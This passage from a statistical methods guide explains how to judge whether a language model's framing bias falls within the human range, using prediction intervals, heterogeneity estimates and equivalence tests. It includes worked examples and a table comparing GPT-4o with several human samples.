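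Each wording needs repeated runs because a single output may be far from typical for its prompt, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. With one run per wording, chance variation between runs would look like an effect of the wording. Averaging over wordings doesn't remove the effects of temperature or model choice, so a team should report results separately for each model and temperature.

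The comparison starts with raw shifts because a model's answers often vary too little to give a usable d. The team can avoid this problem by dividing both the model's shift and the human shift by the standard deviation of people's answers.

### From the human average to a prediction interval

Suppose a team gives a framing task to 11 human samples of about 500 people each. The average d is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.08 and a tau of 0.25. The model's d on the same scale is 0.90. (All these numbers are invented.)

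The 95% confidence interval for the human average is 0.60 ± 2.26 × 0.08, or about 0.42 to 0.78. The multiplier 2.26 comes from the t distribution, which gives wider intervals than the normal curve when there are few samples. The model's score is above this interval, so it is more biased than the average human sample.

To find where a new human sample might fall, let $\mu$ be the true human average and $\hat\mu$ the team's estimate of it. The true effect in the new sample is $\theta_{\text{new}} = \mu + u_{\text{new}}$, where $u_{\text{new}}$ has a standard deviation of tau. The distance between the new sample's effect and the estimated average is therefore

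$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \hat\mu = u_{\text{new}} + (\mu - \hat\mu)$$

The first part has a variance of $\tau^2$ and the second a variance of $SE^2$. The new sample played no part in the estimate, so the two parts are independent and their variances add up. The 95% prediction interval is

$$\hat\mu \pm t\,\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here the square root is $\sqrt{0.0625 + 0.0064}$, or 0.26. Multiplying it by 2.26 gives 0.59, so the interval runs from about 0.01 to 1.19. The model's 0.90 is above the human average but well inside this interval, so an ordinary human sample could be just as biased.

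This formula comes from Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. If the team knew tau exactly, it could use the normal curve's multiplier of 1.96. To allow for error in estimating tau, Higgins and colleagues take the multiplier from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of samples. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this correction as ad hoc. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, use k − 1 instead. With 11 samples the two multipliers are nearly the same, but with three samples the multiplier is 12.7 using k − 2 and 4.3 using k − 1.

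Siemens and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of comparable studies whose true effect would exceed some threshold. They developed this for medical treatments, but the threshold can also be a model's result. In the example, the model is 0.30 above the average, or 1.14 times the combined standard deviation of 0.26, so about 14% of comparable human samples would have a larger effect. This percentage is more informative than "within the human range", which would also describe a model at 0.60.

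More human samples would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 100 samples of the same kind, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.55 to 0.65, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.10 to 1.10. Higgins and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sets of studies that have the same average and confidence interval. One is a set of eight medical trials with no detectable variation, and the other is a set of 80 invented studies whose results vary widely.

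#### What counts as a new sample

A prediction interval applies only to samples similar to those that produced it. If all 11 samples came from online panels and read the same story, the interval applies to other online panels reading that story, not to nurses or to people who read a different story. Holzmeister and colleagues report a median design tau of 0.23 and note that variances from different sources add up, so the team could include that tau to allow roughly for new task designs. The interval would then run from about −0.19 to 1.39. That median comes from other effects, so testing several stories would be much better.

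Observed human results vary more than the true effects do. With only 80 people per sample, the observed effects in this example would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the true effects. If we used the simpler method of checking whether the model lies outside all the observed human results, any model would therefore look more human as the human samples got smaller.

The formula also assumes that true effects follow a normal curve. Replication Index's *Modeling Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses* argues that this assumption matters little for the average but more for the range around it. A normal curve always allows for some reversed effects, even when it is implausible that any group of people would show one. A model with a framing effect of 0.05 falls inside the interval from 0.01 to 1.19, but there may be no group of people with an effect that small.

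### Adding the model's own uncertainty

The example so far assumes that the model's 0.90 is exact. Suppose it has a standard error of 0.10, mostly from differences between wordings. The gap between the model and the human average is 0.30, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.10^2}$, or 0.13. With the same multiplier, the interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.59, so the model is only just distinguishable from the human average. The model would not be distinguishable if its standard error were 0.12.

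For the gap between the model and a new human sample, all three sources of uncertainty count:

$$D \pm t\,\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE_{\text{human}}^2 + SE_{\text{model}}^2}$$

This interval runs from −0.33 to 0.93, and most of its width comes from tau.

If people and the model read the same wordings, the team can calculate the gap between their results for each wording and then average the gaps. If a wording raises the effect by the same amount in both, that increase cancels out.

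### How well a few samples can estimate tau

Eleven samples give only a rough estimate of tau. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for tau runs from about 0.16 to 0.46. If the standard error stays at 0.08, the prediction interval would be 0.20 to 1.00 with a tau of 0.16, and −0.46 to 1.66 with a tau of 0.46. The model at 0.90 is inside both intervals. A model at 1.30 would be outside the human range if tau were 0.16 or 0.25 but inside it if tau were 0.46, so a careful team would call that result uncertain.

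The same problem occurs in real data. Higgins and colleagues used 14 studies that compared people with eating disorders and healthy people on a task-switching test. The average difference was 0.36, with a confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.53 and a prediction interval of −0.01 to 0.74. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those studies in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* and estimated tau at 0.15, with a confidence interval of 0 to 0.49. If tau were 0.49, the prediction interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.4. They therefore recommend reporting tau with its own confidence interval.

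*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses to measure what share of true effects these intervals cover. With seven studies and substantial variation between them, intervals from the formula above covered only about 80% to 90% of true effects on average. A more elaborate method averaged close to 95%, even with five studies, but about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of true effects and a few covered only 20% to 60%. A team with five human samples can't tell how much its own interval covers.

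An estimated tau of zero poses the opposite danger, because it makes the prediction interval about as narrow as the confidence interval. A team that relied on the zero estimate for the disease problem in Many Labs 1, for example, would be too ready to place a model outside the human range.

### Samples are not persons

A prediction interval for samples describes group averages. A model with a larger effect than 86% of comparable human samples isn't necessarily more biased than 86% of people, because individuals can vary much more than group averages do. An average also hides people who don't respond at all. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest that researchers planning a study of a direct intervention in medicine or social science assume by default that half the participants will be unaffected.

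An experiment that shows each person only one version of a problem can't measure any individual's shift, but it can set limits on how many people shift. In the original disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme under the first wording and 22% under the second. If each person would always give the same answer to a given version, between 50% (72 − 22) and 72% of people would switch from the certain programme to the gamble. In the Many Labs replication, where the shift was at most 29 points, the two percentages would be about 64.5% and 35.5%. Anywhere from 29% to 64.5% of people could then switch, so the replication doesn't show whether most people have this bias.

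To support the claim that a model is "more biased than most people", a team has to measure each person's bias. It could give everyone 20 framing problems, with a random half worded as gains and the rest as losses. The difference between a person's answers to the two halves measures that person's bias. Nobody sees the same problem in both wordings, so nobody can notice that the numbers match. Some biases suit this kind of within-person comparison. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, compared each participant's ratings of repeated statements with the same participant's ratings of new ones.

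Someone's shift on one day also includes chance variation, such as a lapse of attention, which makes people look more different from each other than they really are. Testing everyone twice separates the two. If $s$ is the standard deviation of people's measured shifts on one occasion and $r$ is the correlation between the two occasions, the standard deviation of their stable shifts is

$$\omega = s\sqrt{r}$$

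Suppose people shift by 10 points on average, $s$ is 20 points and $r$ is 0.25. Stable shifts then have a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that shifts by 18 points on the same problems is 0.8 standard deviations above the average. If stable shifts follow a normal curve, the model is more biased than about 79% of people. Without the correction, the figure would be 66%. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses human answers from two occasions for a similar purpose, to separate lasting differences between people from the noise of a single occasion.

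### Showing that a model is as biased as people

A nonsignificant difference between a model and people doesn't show that they are equally biased, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team first sets a margin, the largest difference it considers too small to matter. It then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. Combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes, shown here for a margin of 0.2 either way.

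| Model minus human average | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | −0.11 to 0.21 | as biased as people, within the margin |
| 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.46 | more biased |
| 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.18 | more biased, but too slightly to matter |
| 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 | −0.19 to 0.39 | undetermined |

The margin should depend on what the difference would do in practice. For example, *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, chosen because patients with back pain say they feel slightly better once their score improves by that much. A hospital could similarly set its margin by deciding how many extra misdirected interviews per thousand it would tolerate.

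Testing for equivalence within a narrow margin requires many participants. According to Lakens's calculations, an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero requires about 429 participants per condition for a margin of 0.2 and 1,713 for a margin of 0.1. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, applies the test to differences between model and human effects with a margin of 0.05, which by the same formula requires about 6,850 per condition. These calculations assume that the model's result is exact and cover only one human population.

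In the example with 11 samples, even a model at 0.60 would fail the test with a margin of 0.1, because the 90% interval for the human average extends 0.15 either way. With a margin of 0.2, only a model between about 0.55 and 0.65 would pass. The model at 0.90 fails with either margin, although it is well inside the prediction interval. A team can say that such a model is within the range of human samples, but not that it is as biased as people.

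### One model against several baselines

When more than one human baseline is defensible, a paper can report how the model compares with each. The table does this for GPT-4o, whose answers shifted by 41 percentage points in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. The human figures come from tests of the disease problem in 1981, in Many Labs 1 and on five online platforms in 2021. The intervals are rough calculations from the published results and don't include the uncertainty in GPT-4o's result.

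| People the claim is about | Human shift in points | 95% interval | GPT-4o's shift of 41 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| students like those tested in 1981 | 50 | 40 to 60 | no clear difference |
| people like those in Many Labs 1, on average | at most 29 | up to about 31 | more biased |
| Prolific members | 50 | 42 to 59 | slightly less biased |
| MTurk workers | 36 | 26 to 45 | no clear difference |
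| Qualtrics panel members | 24 | 14 to 33 | more biased |
| the average of five online platforms | 34 | 17 to 51 | no clear difference |
| a new platform similar to those five | 34 | −5 to 73 | within the human range |

Allowing for even a little uncertainty in GPT-4o's own result would change the Prolific verdict to "no clear difference". The comparison also doesn't meet the requirement of identical materials, because GPT-4o read four stories and these people read only one.

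The last row is a prediction interval. Across the five platforms, tau is about 11 points and the standard error of the average is about 5. With the multiplier of 3.18 for five samples, the interval is 78 points wide.

### Does every model look human?

A critic could object that with intervals that wide, almost any model will count as human. This is a fair complaint about the last row of the table. Llama 4 Maverick, with a shift of 79 points, is just outside the interval. It would be inside if another paraphrase lowered its shift by seven points, which is the smallest difference between paraphrases for any model in that experiment.

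The interval is wide mainly because five platforms are too few to give a good estimate of how much people vary. If a model falls inside it, the data can't distinguish the model from ordinary human samples. To learn more, the team can test more human samples or make a narrower claim. For a claim about Prolific members alone, a good sample of Prolific members is enough, and differences between platforms don't matter.

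A team with only one human sample can't estimate tau, but it can report how much variation between samples it would take to overturn its conclusion. Holzmeister and colleagues call this the heterogeneity buffer and calculate it by dividing the test statistic by its critical value. Suppose a model's d is 0.90, the human sample's is 0.50, and the standard error of the difference is 0.10. The difference is four standard errors, so the buffer is 4/1.96, or 2.04. The conclusion therefore holds unless variation between samples more than doubles the standard error, which happens once tau exceeds about 0.18. It would hold at a tau of 0.06, the median in multi-site replications, but not at the 0.2 to 0.3 that seems plausible for framing across online panels.

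Prediction intervals are also narrow for many effects that people don't show. In the multi-site replications, effects with an average near zero had a mean tau of only 0.018. With 36 samples and a standard error of 0.02, the prediction interval would be about −0.05 to 0.05, and a model with a d of 0.3 would be far outside it. Such cases may be common. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large set of replications, models gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Some of the models' effects may be tiny, so their size still has to be checked against the human range.

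A reversed effect can also be informative. If people consistently take fewer risks when a text mentions gains and a model reliably takes more, the model differs from them in the direction of the effect, not just its size, so the exact width of the human range matters less. The reversal would need to hold across several wordings, since one odd prompt could produce it.

A model's effects can each be similar in size to human effects but form a pattern that people don't show. Suppose the 11 samples read two stories, and the framing effect is on average 0.30 larger for the first story, with a standard error of 0.04 and a tau of 0.05 for that difference. The prediction interval for the difference is about 0.16 to 0.44. A model with an effect of 0.5 on the first story and 0.9 on the second could be within the human range on each story, but its difference of −0.4 is far outside the interval. Differences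 like this can vary less across samples than the effects themselves, because a sample that is unusually sensitive to wording may show larger effects on both stories. But the team has to check that the pattern is stable in people. The default effect was larger than the framing effect on MTurk and smaller on Prolific, so a model could show either order and still resemble one of those groups.
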